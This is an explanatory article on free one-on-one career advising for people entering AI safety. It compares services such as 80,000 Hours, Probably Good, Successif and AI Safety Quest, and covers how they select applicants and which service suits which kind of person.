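# One-on-one career advising for people entering AI safety

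## What one-on-one career advising for AI safety is

In one-on-one career advising for AI safety, an adviser who knows the field talks with someone who wants to work in it about their career. AI safety here means technical, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The advising call is nearly always free, and it usually takes place over video and lasts 30 to 60 minutes. Several non-profits offer these calls, including 80,000 Hours, which is the best known, Probably Good, Successif and AI Safety Quest. Two others, AI Safety Support and Arkose, have closed.

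### The work, and why it is hard to enter

People in AI safety worry about large-scale harms. 80,000 Hours' current strategy lists AI systems that seek power for their own goals, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats that AI makes worse. Researchers test how AI models behave and try out ways to make them safer. Engineers build the successful ideas into AI companies' products. MATS Research, a non-profit that trains researchers, points out that a change that cuts harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Policy staff spend much of their time explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. Operations staff handle hiring, money and events. People outside the field often don't realise how wide this range of work is. Someone without a machine learning background, for example, may not know that a policy team could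 use them. Successif, which advises experienced professionals, counts this lack of awareness among the main obstacles its advisees face.

The field is also small. 80,000 Hours estimates that "only a few thousand people" work in it, compared with the millions who work on conventional social issues. Many people in the field know each other, which affects who gets hired. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the independent researcher Alex Altair describes vetting applicants for his new team. He can easily take on someone he already knows, but a stranger is "literally a random person from the internet" whom he has to check from scratch.

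MATS Research found a more structural reason when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Few senior researchers can supervise others, and each can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations look for people who need very little of it. They also want strong evidence before they hire, because a bad hire takes up time they are short of. They trust having worked with the candidate, or hearing from a colleague who has, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. These findings are impressions from conversations, with fewer interviews on the policy side, and they make the fellowship that MATS Research runs look valuable, but they fit what applicants report.

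*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article, draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, yet other posts stay open for months. The field has few standard qualifications that both candidates and employers understand. Nine candidates did not know which signals employers were looking for, and three organisations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Some job advertisements used terms with no equivalent in other industries, so specialists who might have applied had trouble finding them. "There are gates and keys and locks that you don't understand," said one person who had been through a transition programme. Most of the professionals interviewed came forward after reading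 an earlier article on the same theme, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented.

An advising call addresses part of this. An adviser who talks to employers can tell an advisee which parts of her record they will value, and can sometimes introduce her to someone whose judgment they trust. A call can't immediately increase the number of supervisors. If MATS Research is right about the bottleneck, advice to juniors affects which of them enter the field more than how many do. Advice to experienced people may do more to increase the total, since they could supervise others once they join. Successif and Arkose both aimed their calls at this group.

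### The advising call and its neighbours

Most services run the call in much the same way. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, the adviser reviews the options the advisee is considering and suggests next steps, including particular jobs. The adviser may also introduce the advisee to an expert, employer or funder. The call might focus on which subject to take next or how to spend a vacation if the advisee is a student, or on a single vacancy that needs their particular experience if they are late in another career.

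One call is the norm. Arkose spoke with 311 machine learning professionals, 96% of them only once. The calls averaged 37 minutes and ranged from 10 to 79. In about 2021, Niel and Michelle of the 80,000 Hours one-on-one team wrote that they mostly stopped at one call because they had a waiting list and the first conversation often seemed the most useful. They were unsure of the second reason and wanted to test it, since an adviser who knows someone's situation in more depth might do better on the next call. Successif instead holds several sessions with the same person throughout a career change.

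People confuse advising with four other services, partly because the same organisations often provide them.

A job board is a published list of vacancies. The 80,000 Hours board lists publicly advertised roles that its staff think are promising, either for the good the job does or for the skills and standing it builds. Anyone can read it, and readers work out for themselves whether a role suits them. Advisers also use job boards, but they add their own judgement about the person they are advising.

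A headhunter searches a database of candidates for an employer and sends the employer a shortlist, whereas an adviser helps a particular person decide what to do next. Someone can get good career advice for years without ever appearing on a shortlist. 80,000 Hours offers both in one career services programme, and the team that Niel and Michelle described was formed by merging earlier advising and headhunting teams. They had tried starting from vacancies and approaching likely candidates. Their best guess, though fairly uncertain, was that this did less good than talking to people who had applied through the website, partly because the adviser learns a lot from the application form before the call. They set headhunting aside then, but 80,000 Hours has since resumed it.

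Mentoring lasts for months. Career Advising Meta Forum's *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, a 2025 survey by advisers from several services, gives the example of Magnify Mentoring, which pairs people from under-represented groups with a mid-career or senior professional for six months. A mentor can see when a plan goes wrong and help fix it, while an adviser usually hears the plan only once. Niel and Michelle said their own calls left this gap, and hoped others would help people set a career plan and then check in on it periodically.

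Training programmes teach the work itself. They range from part-time courses to fellowships, in which participants carry out a project under a mentor, often over about three months. Fellows finish with a piece of work and a person who can vouch for it. The employers in the MATS Research interviews trusted this kind of evidence most, though some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. An adviser can't provide such evidence in an hour's conversation, but can help someone decide whether to apply for a fellowship. That decision matters because places are scarce. Transformer reports that the admission rate at MATS, the fellowship that MATS Research runs, is nearly as low as Harvard's.

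### Effective altruism, donors and the counterfactual

Many of these services grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Transformer describes how it began as a small community occupied with things like malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation. It came to regard catastrophe from AI as one of the most important problems, and it did so early, when few others were paying attention. That is part of the reason its members and donors now dominate the funding of AI safety. The largest name among those donors is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

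The connection to effective altruism affects the advice. An ordinary careers counsellor mostly takes a client's aims as given. 80,000 Hours first compares problems by how much is at stake, how much extra work would help and how few people are already working on them, and on that basis ranks AI well ahead of everything else. An advisee who shares this approach but not the ranking can still benefit from the call, while one who rejects the approach will probably find the conversation odd. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of the effective altruism ecosystem, but says it acts on its own views and has a much wider audience than the movement. Among the other services in the Career Advising Meta Forum's survey, some serve a single country, and others serve doctors, management consultants, Christians or people who want to work for farmed animals, so AI safety is only one of the subjects these organisations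 advise on.

Drawing advisers from one movement has a drawback. Five of the people on the hiring side in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described screening questions about values that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended or whether she used its vocabulary. Advisers from the same background can explain that vocabulary to an outsider, but they may also share the hirers' blind spots about what outsiders bring.

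The calls are free because donors pay for them. 80,000 Hours says donors do this because many advisees go on to have a greater impact over their careers than they would have otherwise. A reader commenting on Niel and Michelle's post quoted the advising page at the time as putting the cost at hundreds of dollars per person. Universities and recruiters sell career help to students or employers, whereas these donors pay to change what advisees do with their careers, mostly for the benefit of other people.

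The counterfactual is what would have happened without the service. If an advisee starts a job in June that she would have found by herself in September, the counterfactual effect of the call is three months of work, not a whole career. If she had not applied, the employer would have hired the runner-up, so the employer's gain is the difference between the two candidates. Services can't observe what would have happened, so they have to estimate it, usually by asking advisees, who are also guessing.

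The same commenter made this criticism of 80,000 Hours. The commenter argued that by choosing people "for whom you'll have useful things to say", its advisers picked those who needed no help, and that the testimonials on its website came from people like a machine learning PhD student at Cambridge and the president of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. The team replied that guidance and introductions were among the useful things its advisers had to say, so selecting for usefulness should favour people who lacked them. It added that the website described people as they were a year or two after the call, because it took that long to learn whether the call had helped. As far as the team could recall, the law student had not been president when they spoke. The reply addresses that example better than the general worry, because any service that picks promising applicants will later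 be able to point to successful advisees, whether or not the calls helped.

### A short timeline

- July 2011: Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded the organisation that took the name 80,000 Hours about a year later, as EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* records, and its staff have given one-on-one advice from the start.
- November 2020: Linda Linsefors announced AI Safety Support, a charity for people trying to enter the field, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*.
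- May 2022: EA Pathfinder began helping mid-career and senior professionals, and within about a year it had become Successif.
- May 2023: Probably Good (2023) opened its first applications for one-on-one advising.
- July 2023: JJ Hepburn put AI Safety Support on "an indefinite pause", while AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that the directory *Advisors* still listed as active in March 2026, was taking on several of its duties.
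- December 2023 to June 2025: Arkose held its calls with machine learning professionals and then closed.
- March 2025: 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced a narrower focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.
- 2025: Probably Good relaunched its one-on-one advising, and by November it had roughly doubled the number of people it could see, as it reported in *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025).
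- September 2026: 80,000 Hours' *AI Uplift for Careers* introduced readers to an AI adviser that anyone can use without applying.

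## Choosing a service

The choice depends mostly on how much work experience someone has and whether they have already decided to work on AI. Successif advises only experienced people who want to work on AI risk, while AI Safety Quest will help a complete beginner. 80,000 Hours leans towards experienced people and towards AI. Probably Good is open to people with any amount of experience, whether or not they have chosen AI. People can use more than one service.

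### The four main services

80,000 Hours talks to the most people, roughly 1,400 to 1,600 a year by the Career Advising Meta Forum's 2025 count. *Open position*, its May 2026 advert for new advisers, described the conversations as largely about AI safety, with a smaller share on biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas. People hoping to work on another of its top problems, such as animal welfare, can still apply, but Huon Porteous wrote while running the advising team that they would face a higher bar.

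The team has also changed whom it looks for. An earlier version of its advising page gave no preferred years of experience. In 80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI*, which replaced that page, the team says it now focuses on people who could soon make a big difference, either in their current job or by taking their experience to a new one. These people have often worked for at least five years. The team suggests its AI adviser to anyone unsure whether they fit. Students can still apply, though their chances have probably fallen.

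Advising at 80,000 Hours is usually a single half-hour call, according to one of its advisers. The team is most interested in speaking to someone again if their situation has changed, for example because they have finished a degree or dropped the cause they had planned to work on. Advisees choose which of the five advisers to book. They need no background in AI and can come with just one question. Advisers can tell experienced people which roles employers struggle to fill. They also test the reasoning behind decisions such as leaving a job, and say so when they think someone would do more good by staying. 80,000 Hours also headhunts for employers from a database of more than 16,000 candidates, according to De Santis in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*.

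Probably Good advises people at all career stages and across many causes, including AI. Some applicants want criticism of a plan, while others are just starting to consider what a useful career might be. The Career Advising Meta Forum described its main audience a little more narrowly, as advanced students and early to mid-career professionals. It typically holds one meeting and then follows up. It has also experimented with referrals, headhunting and closer, longer-term support.

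Probably Good's *Personal Career Advising* warns that its small team may not be able to meet all applicants, but encourages people who are unsure to apply anyway. Probably Good is unusually welcoming to groups and runs workshops for them. When a university organiser asked whether it could cope with everyone finishing an introductory course, such as the 13 or so participants each quarter at the University of Chicago, it said yes and encouraged all of them to apply.

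*Why you should apply for career advising* describes one advisee's call. The advisee was sceptical beforehand, partly because another application for advising had failed. In under an hour, the adviser raised points the advisee would probably not have thought of, and the advisee also valued talking to someone with so many relevant contacts. The advisee posted the account soon after the call, before any of the next steps had time to work out, so it is better evidence about the conversation than about its results.

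Successif takes people with at least five years' experience, and typically ten or more, who want to move into technical or policy work on AI risk. In 2023 it reserved one-to-one sessions mainly for people already committed to AI, and said it might refer others elsewhere. Advising can last several months. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* reports more than 400 sessions with over 200 people. That is an average of about two each, so many advisees had only a few sessions, although some were presumably still partway through.

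Successif offers more beyond its calls than the other three services do. It holds mock interviews, comments on application documents, runs a Discord group for people making the same move, and matches advisees with jobs and courses. Its advisers check on progress and help with confidence, but they aren't therapists, don't write applications and can't guarantee a job. Successif describes a school principal who was offered a job managing research at an AI governance think tank, and a digital designer who was offered one directing projects at an alignment organisation (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Successif chose these examples, so they don't show how often such moves happen.

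Successif also screens its applicants. In *Application Scorer*, it advertised for a contractor to rate applications against a weighted rubric and recommend an advising track for each person. A staff member said in an online forum comment that Successif had expanded and was admitting a high proportion of applicants.

AI Safety Quest offers 30-minute "navigation calls" to people at various levels of experience. Volunteers it has trained help advisees choose which areas to focus on and what to do next, and connect people with similar interests. When recruiting in autumn 2025, the organization said these navigators typically aren't experts in AI safety but are confident about learning their way around the field and finding resources for their peers.

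Someone from AI Safety Quest commented on *New homepage for AI safety resources* that about a third of its calls could be a guided walk through AISafety.com, a website with ten pages of resources for people entering the field. The people who run the site had found that many regular users knew only one or two of those pages. Half an hour of this guidance could save a beginner many evenings of searching, but someone who already knows the site well would get much less from it.

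### Services for particular groups

AISafety.com also keeps the fullest list of advisers, called *Advisors*. Robertson and Elverlin (2025) launched it in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* because many people who wanted to work on AI safety didn't know advising calls existed. Robertson wrote that he got his own position largely thanks to a call with 80,000 Hours. One version of the list dated 16 March 2026 shows 19 active advisers and 3 inactive ones. Another with the same date shows 21 active advisers, adding Alignment Ecosystem Development, which holds a monthly call for people who want to volunteer, and Gergő Gáspár, who directs the European Network for AI Safety and gives career advice.

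The list is unranked and includes both established organisations and individuals. Four of the 19 don't give career advice as such. Pip Foweraker helps researchers with grants, tax and budgets, and Katalina Hernandez helps them with European AI and data protection law. Gurkenglas (a pseudonym) advises on mathematics, coding and alignment research, and Sync Coaching works on team cohesion and personal effectiveness. These four will be more useful to people already working in AI safety than to people trying to enter the field.

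Most of the other services listed are for one kind of person. High Impact Professionals serves mid-career and senior people interested in any high-impact cause. Its main offer, the Impact Accelerator, is a six-week group programme that includes one-to-one conversations with facilitators and other participants. It also keeps a directory of professionals that more than 200 organisations can search. Consultants for Impact works with current and former business consultants. Its advisers know how consultants usually leave their firms. After one or two calls, they keep in touch and help with hiring rounds.

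Two services on the list focus on experienced people moving into AI safety. Impact Academy runs a programme of career coaching, conversations with experts and personal introductions. The Pivot Track at Safe AI Germany gives one-to-one strategy advice to mid-career and senior people in Germany. Its advisers know the local employers and networks, which is its advantage over Successif.

The Center on Long-Term Risk advises people who want to reduce "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. This is a narrow interest even within the field, and a general adviser may have little to say about it. Effective Thesis advises students from bachelor's to PhD level on choosing research that could lead to a useful career, and supports them in carrying it out. Magnify Mentoring offers the six-month mentoring already described to people from under-represented groups, especially women,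 non-binary and trans people. Impactful Government Careers advises UK civil servants and people who want to join them. National groups outside the list can also help. AI Safety Poland, for example, offers students and early-career people 30-minute consultations that cover both international options and Polish contacts.

At least one service, SteadRise, has appeared since March. It was on neither version of the March list, but *Lateral Workshop applications* names it as a source of free online advising, alongside Successif, High Impact Professionals, 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. In that piece, Jacob gave next steps for people whom his three-day programme for experienced professionals had turned down in summer 2026. SteadRise says it finds and supports experienced people for AI safety, and it has been hiring an executive team to expand.

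BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, isn't on the March list either, but it offers advising through its courses and grants. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* lists one-to-one advising among the support for a course community of more than 8,000 people. BlueDot says it rejects over half of the course's applicants. Its *Career Transition Grants* fund people to move into the field full-time, and grantees review their plans with BlueDot at regular check-ins. For a separate call with an adviser, BlueDot has introduced its community to other services. It hosted *Inside Successif*, an online session with Successif's advisers, and *How to (actually) get a job that makes a difference*, a Probably Good workshop whose attendees could then apply for Probably Good's advising.

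| Service | Who can get advice | Fields | What the advisee gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Now mostly people with 5+ years' work; selective | Mostly AI, some biosecurity and nuclear risk | Usually one call of about half an hour; introductions; a separate AI adviser open to anyone |
| Probably Good | Students to senior professionals; can't see everyone | Many causes | Usually one call of under an hour, then follow-up; workshops for groups |
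| Successif | 5+ years' experience, typically 10+; scores applications | AI risk only | Several calls over months; mock interviews; peer group; job matching |
| AI Safety Quest | Any level of experience | AI safety | A 30-minute call with a trained volunteer |
| High Impact Professionals | Mid-career and senior people; limited places | Any high-impact cause | Six-week group programme; searchable directory |
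| Consultants for Impact | Current and former business consultants | Many causes | One or two calls, then continuing contact |
| Impact Academy | Experienced professionals | AI safety | Programme with coaching and introductions |
| Safe AI Germany, Pivot Track | Mid-career and senior people in Germany | AI safety | One-to-one strategy advice with local knowledge |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | People focused on s-risks | Extreme suffering in the long term | Career advice |
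| Effective Thesis | Students, bachelor's to PhD | Many causes, through research | Mentoring and thesis support |
| Magnify Mentoring | People from under-represented groups | Any cause | Six months with a mentor |
| Impactful Government Careers | Civil servants and people seeking government jobs | UK government | Career advice and support |

### Whom to approach first

Someone new to AI safety needs to find out what kinds of work exist and which might suit them. AI Safety Quest is a sensible place to start because its trained volunteers can help with that. The AI adviser from 80,000 Hours can answer many of the same questions at any hour and suggest vacancies from the job board.

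Beginners should do some reading before applying to a more selective service. Jacob's programme received over 700 applications, and he says most of the unsuccessful ones came from people who hadn't absorbed the field's priorities. He guesses that people pick these up from many sources at once, but doesn't think it takes very long. 80,000 Hours says in *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising* that it is much more likely to accept people who have explored the books, articles and videos it recommends, and more likely to be able to help them. A beginner therefore loses little by waiting a few weeks to apply.

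Machine learning researchers have had a harder time choosing a service since Arkose closed. Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* invited professors, PhD students, and researchers and engineers in industry, and none of the services in the table concentrates on this group. Arkose's calls covered jobs, grants, access to computing power, and possible mentors and collaborators. The help beyond jobs matters to a professor, who may want to move a laboratory toward safety questions without changing employer.

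Professors therefore seem to have lost the most. Industry researchers with five years of experience can go to Successif, and PhD students can go to Effective Thesis if they haven't settled on a topic. For any of the three groups, 80,000 Hours is probably the best substitute. Its advisees can choose to book Sudhanshu Kasewa, who has been a research engineer and a PhD student in robotics. Gurkenglas is an option for someone whose question is about the research itself.

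People planning to found an AI safety organisation have lost specialist advice too. The other two inactive entries on AISafety.com's list are Nonlinear, which advised people considering founding one, and Charity Entrepreneurship's career advice, which served founders and start-up staff in general. 80,000 Hours said in its May 2026 advert that it wanted to try using advising to find potential founders and pitch ideas to them. Its team now includes Jack Rafferty, who founded a charity that works against lead poisoning.

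A senior manager's choice depends first on how much help they want. Successif suits someone who expects a search lasting months, with interviews to practise for and rejections to get over, because the same adviser can follow the whole process. A single conversation with 80,000 Hours should be enough for someone with one decision to make, such as whether to accept an offer. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that experienced people are the hardest to hire, particularly in policy, law, operations and management, so a manager from another industry may have skills the field needs. Former consultants and people in Germany have their own services, which are worth trying early because their advisers have seen many similar career changes.

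Civil servants have a reason to start with an adviser who specialises in government. Many could do useful work on AI by changing posts within government, and an adviser who mostly sends people to non-profits may know little about how to do that. In the UK, Impactful Government Careers is the specialist service. In the United States, Jacob recommends the Horizon Institute, which offers advising, workshops and career accelerators for people interested in AI policy. Civil servants who also want training could apply for Successif's *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, a free 17-week programme in which participants plan a policy change and write an article for publication.

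Probably Good is the natural first choice for someone undecided between causes, because its advisers aren't looking mainly for people who will work on AI. 80,000 Hours also invites undecided people to apply, and says that talking through which problem to work on is one of the most helpful things its advisers do. But an undecided person who leans towards, say, farmed animals will face the higher bar that Porteous described. Successif isn't suitable for undecided people, since it helps those who have already chosen a cause.

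Applying to more than one service is usually sensible. When a reader asked whether to go to Probably Good, 80,000 Hours or both, Probably Good said its best advice was "to simply apply to both!" It didn't give reasons, but the 80,000 Hours form takes only about ten minutes. Whether the 80,000 Hours team can help sometimes depends on luck, such as whether an adviser knows of a suitable role that month, so a refusal from one service is weak evidence that another will refuse. If two advisers disagree about what someone should do, that person at least learns that the question is open.

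Applying for advising involves some paperwork. *Why you should apply for career advising* describes filling in yet another document about career plans before the call as boring, but reports that the document gave the meeting its structure and helped identify missing options. Someone applying to two services can write one set of answers and adapt it. With four or five services, the extra advice probably wouldn't be worth the extra forms, and the time would be better spent applying for jobs.

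### What a bad match looks like

A first-year student with no job offers, still undecided between research and policy, would gain little from an adviser whose strength is helping people choose between offers. The adviser could compare two employers in detail and might know people at both, but would end up explaining the basics and sending a reading list. The student could get the same help from the 80,000 Hours career guide, and someone who did have two offers would wait longer for a call. An 80,000 Hours adviser gave first-year students as an example of people who would benefit more from reading the guide, and added that some of the people the team turns down are doing great work.

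A navigation call is a poor fit for a director of operations with fifteen years' experience. Her questions are likely to be about pay, seniority and which employers would take an outsider seriously. The volunteer on the call can show her the websites and courses, but may never have hired anyone or spoken to the organisations she might join. Successif or 80,000 Hours would suit her better, even if she had to wait a few weeks.

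People whose situations have changed substantially should reconsider which advising service to use, rather than return by default to the first one. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes trying to move into the field from freelance web design. Near the start, she booked calls with Probably Good and AI Safety Quest. The advisers confirmed that the field needed her skills and encouraged her to prioritise her volunteer work and take a course. She did so, and by June 2026 she had almost finished projects for two organisations and had some promising leads, but no confirmed paid contract. The advice suited a newcomer who lacked knowledge of the field. Six months later she had that knowledge and needed paid work, so an adviser who could introduce her to employers or work with her on applications would have suited her better.

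Some people use "AI safety" to include problems these services don't focus on, such as biased hiring software or their company's compliance with the EU's AI Act. BlueDot tells such people that its strategy course isn't for them and points them to other training. Jacob says that many valid risks are better suited to neighbouring fields, because AI safety organisations currently support work on a particular set of concerns. An adviser at Successif or 80,000 Hours would probably have few contacts to offer. A professional body in compliance or an organisation that works on AI ethics would be a better place to ask.

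## Applying and being selected

80,000 Hours advisers have time to speak with only a small share of applicants, and the team has explained in some detail how it chooses them. Other services are less selective, and some barely screen applicants.

### The 80,000 Hours application

The application is an online form that takes about ten minutes. When Porteous described it in 2025, it had only two substantive questions. Applicants name the problem areas they think are most pressing and sketch the career options they are considering. The form also lists things they might have read, though the team doesn't expect anyone to have read them all. A couple of paragraphs about their current thinking is enough, even if they are still very unsure.

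According to 80,000 Hours' *Apply for advising*, an applicant's answers also help set the agenda for the call if the application succeeds, and every applicant receives a copy by email. The copy is worth keeping as a draft for applications to other services.

80,000 Hours publishes five things it looks for in an applicant:

- social impact is one of their main career goals
- they take an analytical approach to social impact and career choice
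- they already know something of the basic principles in its career guide
- they are interested in working on its list of pressing problems, especially risks from AI
- they have the ability to excel in a challenging career

The criteria are listed without weights. An applicant's answers can show the first four fairly directly, but reviewers have to infer the fifth from what the applicant has done so far. Since the team now focuses on people who could make a big difference soon, work experience probably counts for more than the list suggests.

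Software does the first review, using criteria the team developed from more than 20,000 applications staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 advising calls. When the team is highly confident that a staff member would make the same decision as the software, it may act on that decision without anyone reading the application. In many other cases, a staff member also reviews the application. Staff periodically check that the automated decisions still match their own. The team doesn't say what share of applications a person reads or how often staff and software disagree.

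In the November 2025 version of its advising page, *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, 80,000 Hours called the application reviewer "an AI system" but also told applicants that its team read every application individually, which was hard to reconcile. By September 2026, it had dropped the second statement and was calling the reviewer "an automated system". It is possible that no one will read what an applicant writes.

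Criteria based on past decisions can repeat past mistakes. Advisers know how calls went with the people they accepted, but they never spoke to most of the people they rejected, so their records contain little evidence of which rejections were wrong. Some rejections were wrong. Porteous knows of people the team turned down who went on to successful careers in the field. The team also rejected Porteous when he was organising a university group, and he later ran the team.

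Anyone can email the team to ask for a re-review. This makes most sense when the form left out an important fact or included something easy to misunderstand, such as a job title that means little outside one industry. An email that points to the fact in a sentence or two is easier to act on than a general appeal.

Applicants usually waited about two weeks for an answer, but the newest version of 80,000 Hours' *Application received* page gives two to three weeks. According to the page, applicants with an urgent decision should mention it in the application and also email a brief explanation, because the team may be able to move faster. The page also warns that Gmail may file the reply under "Promotions". Successful applicants get a link for booking the call and a request for some extra information.

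### How many applicants get a call

80,000 Hours published its yearly totals in a review covering 2023 to mid-2025. Dividing calls by applications gives the last column.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

Applications grew more than tenfold in four years, while calls grew less than fivefold. In 2024, applications rose by 19% but calls fell by 13%.

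The last column is only a rough acceptance rate. Some January calls go to people who applied in December, some accepted applicants never book a call, and some calls are second conversations with the same person. Anyone who applied twice in a year presumably counts twice. The totals are also best guesses, and 80,000 Hours has revised some older figures because it changed how it tracks them.

A given person's chances also may not have fallen as much as the ratio, since the people applying have changed. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025, then cut back because the adverts weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. Many of the extra applicants may have come from that advertising and been a poor match for a call. A well-matched applicant in 2024 probably had much better odds than one in seven, though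 worse than in 2020.

The team has also raised its bar for accepting applicants, which the mid-2025 review estimates has led to about 20% fewer calls. One reason the review gives for the change is staffing, the main limit on the programme's growth. The review doesn't date the change, so the 20% may overlap with the fall in 2024. According to the review, the team expected to hold around 1,400 calls in 2025, which would be slightly more than the year before.

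Later figures are patchy. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, reports that four advisers were aiming for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about 1,200 a year. In September 2026 it was still the newest entry in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews*. The bar for getting a call could change again, since the team's May 2026 advert for new advisers offered one of them the chance to set it.

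In an early plan for expansion, 80,000 Hours called it "a big worry" that more people would fill in the application form without getting to speak to anyone, and it promised to make filling in the form as helpful as possible in itself. Applications exceeded calls by about 600 in 2020 and about 8,100 in 2024.

One reader of the team's posts suggested choosing people by lottery instead, or asking each applicant for a small donation to charity. A donation would discourage casual applicants, but also some who are short of money. A lottery would take less staff time and leave a comparable group of people who had no call, making it easier to measure what the calls achieve. But it would also use scarce advising hours on people the advisers could do little for, which is presumably why the team reviews applications.

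### Applicants who aren't mainly interested in AI

The higher bar for these applicants has two justifications. The first is the argument 80,000 Hours made when it announced its focus on artificial general intelligence in 2025: the risks were serious, few people had worked on them, and most of the very best ways to have an impact through a career now involved AI. The second is that the advisers can help more in some fields than others. Hoskin, an adviser who answered readers' questions for the team in 2023, said the team had most to offer in the fields it knew best, which included AI safety, policy and biosecurity. Even someone who rejects the first argument has reason to take the second seriously, because a call with an adviser who has few contacts in farmed animal welfare won't help much with a career in it.

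The team's position has become firmer since then. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board explains that it no longer lists mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because AI progress during 2026 had convinced the manager that "we are entering an all-hands-on-deck situation". The post describes advising as already "strongly TAI-focused", where TAI means transformative AI, or AI that changes the world on a very large scale. The board still lists biosecurity and nuclear security jobs, so applicants interested in those fields have less reason to worry.

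People disagree about how much personal fit matters. In 2023 Hoskin said that differences in how well people suit a field are often larger than the differences between problems. If so, a person who would do excellent work on animal welfare and mediocre work on AI should stay in animal welfare. The job board manager answers that fit for a type of job usually doesn't depend on the cause, because every field needs operations, strategy and communications. That's convincing for an accountant, but less so for someone motivated by concern for animals or skilled in veterinary science. 80,000 Hours accepts that it could be wrong, and sends people looking for such jobs to other boards, including Probably Good's.

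The 2025 change worried people who run university effective altruism groups. One had recommended 80,000 Hours advising to practically every student, whatever their interests, and now feared that students set on animal welfare would be rejected or have a useless conversation. Another organiser worried that AI-focused advice would leave impressionable students feeling pressured or alienated, with less sense of choice. A third person's solution was to recommend the calls only to students who already leaned towards AI, or who were undecided and might suit it, and to tell them plainly what to expect.

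Porteous replied that answering the form's two questions is worthwhile for anyone planning this kind of career, even if the team then says no. He also admitted that some rejections had taken all the momentum out of his own job searches. He advised students interested in one of the organisation's top problems to spend the ten minutes applying unless rejection would trouble them a great deal. That seems right for someone who is undecided. A student committed to another cause would do better to start with Probably Good, and organisers can avoid most of the difficulty by offering their groups several services.

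### Invitations

Some people get advising calls without competing for them. By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had begun contacting talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon to offer them advising. Its advert for new advisers lists active outreach, partnerships, targeted advertising and events as ways to find such people, and mentions reaching more senior audiences. Arkose had similarly relied on emailing researchers.

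Invitations can reach people who wouldn't apply. A senior security engineer who has never heard of 80,000 Hours won't fill in its form, even if an AI safety organisation would like to hire her. But invited people haven't selected themselves by applying. An applicant who has written two paragraphs about pressing problems has shown some interest and given the adviser something to prepare with. The adviser has to gauge an invited person's interest and gather that information in some other way. Invitations also make the table above harder to interpret, since an invited person may have a call without having applied.

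Visible work helps applicants because the team can only invite people it can find. A public report, a conference talk or a colleague's recommendation makes someone easier to find than a good CV that nobody has seen.

### How other services choose

Probably Good has a lower barrier, since applicants don't need to show an interest in AI or to have read a particular set of books. After doubling its capacity in 2025, it asked anyone who might benefit to apply, and asked readers to spread the word. It has kept expanding since, and *We grew ~10x last year* (Probably Good, 2026) attributes that growth to a grant the organization received in late 2024.

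At Successif, a person scores each application. Successif wanted its scorer to judge whether an applicant's background and motivation made them a credible fit for AI safety, and to "assess potential, not just credentials". The scorer also notes anything that rules an applicant out and discusses borderline cases with the team. The job takes two to three hours a week. If each application took ten minutes, the scorer would handle 12 to 18 a week, far fewer than 80,000 Hours receives. This lower volume helps explain how Successif can manage without automated decisions.

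Successif counts work in different fields toward its experience requirement, so five years split between law and teaching count as five years. It generally doesn't count years spent on a PhD, though it makes exceptions. When Successif first reserved most of its one-to-one sessions for people moving into AI work, it kept peer support and group coaching open to other applicants.

AI Safety Quest, by contrast, lets anyone book a navigation call. This works because the calls are short, the navigators are volunteers, and the service is for people who don't yet know the field.

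In May 2026, a former Google employee who does community work for effective altruism in San Francisco tried offering more specialised help with no filter. Their LinkedIn post, "Plea to the Laid-off", invited technology workers who had lost their jobs to book calls through a calendar. People booked 27 calls within 24 hours, and the author then replaced the calendar with an intake form. The form brought in 13 more people while a small grant from BlueDot Impact paid to run the post as an advert for 12 days. By 2 June, only about 11 of the 27 calls had taken place. Some people had cancelled or not turned up, and other calls were still to come.

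The author had expected callers who were already convinced that AI safety mattered and needed help choosing a fellowship or meeting the right people. Many instead needed an introduction to the field. Several came from trust and safety, the teams that keep abuse off online platforms, and assumed that AI safety was the same kind of work. One caller couldn't remember why they had booked. The author concluded that an intake form from the start would have filtered callers. One question about what the caller thought AI safety was might have been enough.

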